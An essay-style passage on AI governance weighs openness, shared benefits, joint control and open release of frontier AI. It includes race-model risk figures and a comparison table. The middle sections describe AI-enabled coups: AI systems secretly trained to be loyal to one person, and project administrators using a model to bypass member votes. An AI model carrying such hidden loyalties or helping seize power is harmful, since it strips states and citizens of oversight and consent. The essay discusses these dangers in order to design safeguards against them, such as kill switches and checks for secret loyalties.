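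Timing also matters, because ideas published long before AI becomes dangerous would probably have spread by then anyway, so early openness does little harm. A developer could therefore publish now and stop later. But Bostrom points out that if a developer is free to stop, its openness isn't a credible promise to share advanced AI. OpenAI, for example, later became secretive.

Openness about safety methods is easier to defend, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Bostrom notes that developers get regular feedback on what a system can do but can more easily fool themselves about whether it is safe. Outsiders who don't share the developers' optimism may therefore contribute more to safety than to capability.

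Sharing the models themselves also raises the risk of misuse and theft. If every holder of a dangerous model has an independent 1% chance each year of misusing it or letting a thief take it, the total yearly risk is about 2% with two holders and nearly 40% with fifty. Better defences would lower these figures, but Bostrom worries about technologies that make attack much cheaper than defence, such as an engineered microbe.

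The fourth premise also depends on how bad each outcome would be. Suppose sharing cuts the risk of domination from 20% to 8% but raises the risk of catastrophe through accident or misuse from 10% to 20%. The total risk falls slightly, from 30% to 28%, so sharing is better if the outcomes are equally bad. If catastrophe is twice as bad as domination, sharing is worse. Someone who expects domination to be permanent and cruel might instead consider it worse than catastrophe. The premise looks doubtful for open release of the strongest models, because release narrows the gap between competitors and nobody can recall the weights. The premise is much easier to accept for safety methods, which add little to either danger.

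### One project or several

Merging rival projects is the most direct way to end a race. In the race model, going from five teams to two roughly halves the risk when *e* is 0.5 and every team's capability is public. A single project would have no rivals, so it could pause for six months of safety work without being overtaken. There would also be fewer copies of the model to guard.

But a single project could also spread one mistake everywhere. Several independent projects might use different designs and notice each other's errors, and if one tried to seize power, the others would have the means to resist. Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world with a single coordinated decision-making body. That body could in principle represent everybody, as supporters of joint development have to hope, but it could also be controlled by a small group, and people often conflate these two outcomes.

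Control could pass to a small group in at least two ways. The host country might send soldiers to the data centres once the project succeeded. The kill switches and divided weights in the Forethought and multi-sovereign designs mainly address this danger. Or the people who run the project every day might use its AI to take power. They could ignore the voting rules, since an administrator who can give the model orders doesn't need a majority of the member states.

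Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this second danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who want to seize a country have always needed help from others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems doing the same work may obey whoever controls them. Someone could also train an AI to be secretly loyal to one person, and a few leaders might keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves.

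The more people a plot needs, the less likely it is to stay secret. If each person has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, a plot that needs 200 people has about a 0.004% chance of staying secret. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance is 77%.

Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train their systems to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check for secret loyalties, and give several independent parties access to advanced capabilities. A joint project could adopt all of these. For example, it could require staff from three countries to approve any change to the model's instructions, and could send every member a record of each order. The project also has to protect the model while it runs, because splitting up the stored weights doesn't help once a data centre has unlocked them.

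If the project's progress were open, the members could supervise it more easily, but the host could also use that information to decide when to take over. Bostrom notes that if a government can see how advanced an AI project is, it knows when it would need to intervene to keep control. The members would therefore need working switches before the project produced anything worth seizing.

A project could also protect states from one another without protecting their citizens. If twelve governments had equal access to an AI that could replace their soldiers, police and civil servants, perhaps none could conquer the others, but each would depend less on the consent of its own people. Rules about what the AI may do for a member government are therefore as important as rules about who gets access to it.

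These safeguards are plausible, but nobody has tested them on a project of this size. The fifth premise is the hardest to be confident about, because a failure might leave nobody able to correct it.

### Which kinds of sharing hold up

The four kinds of sharing fare quite differently against these objections:

| Kind of sharing | Does it prevent domination? | Does it make the race closer? | Does it spread dangerous abilities? | Could it create a single controller? |
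|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint control | Yes, if members can actually stop the project | Not among members, though outsiders may still race | Mainly through theft | Yes |
| Shared benefits | Only a little, since the controller can cut them off | No, and they may reduce enmity | Not much, if the project supervises access | No, but they do little to restrain one |
| Shared safety research | No | Not much, unless the methods also improve capability | Not much | No |
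| Open release | Partly, though chips remain unequal | Yes | Yes | No |

The objections about racing, misuse and concentrated power apply less to shared safety research than to anything else on the list. It should make accidents less likely no matter who is ahead, so rivals can start it before they trust each other. But it won't reassure a government that mainly fears foreign rule, because a rival's perfectly controlled AI would still obey the rival.

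Sharing benefits can reduce enmity without narrowing the lead. In the race model with public capabilities, a leader that is 0.4 ahead runs a 60% risk of disaster when enmity (*e*) is 1. If a share in the profits lowered *e* to 0.5, the risk would fall to 20%. This works only if the other side expects to be paid, and money may do little to reduce enmity if that side expects to lose its independence.

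Open release avoids leaving a single party in control, but at the frontier it is a poor way to limit racing and misuse. It is easier to justify for models well behind the frontier, particularly ones that help people defend their computers.

Joint control is the only kind of sharing that directly addresses decisive control, because only it gives other countries power over what the leader builds next. It is also the kind most exposed to a takeover from inside. Before giving up its own project in return for a vote, Arland would be wise to test whether it and three allies could turn off the shared machines.
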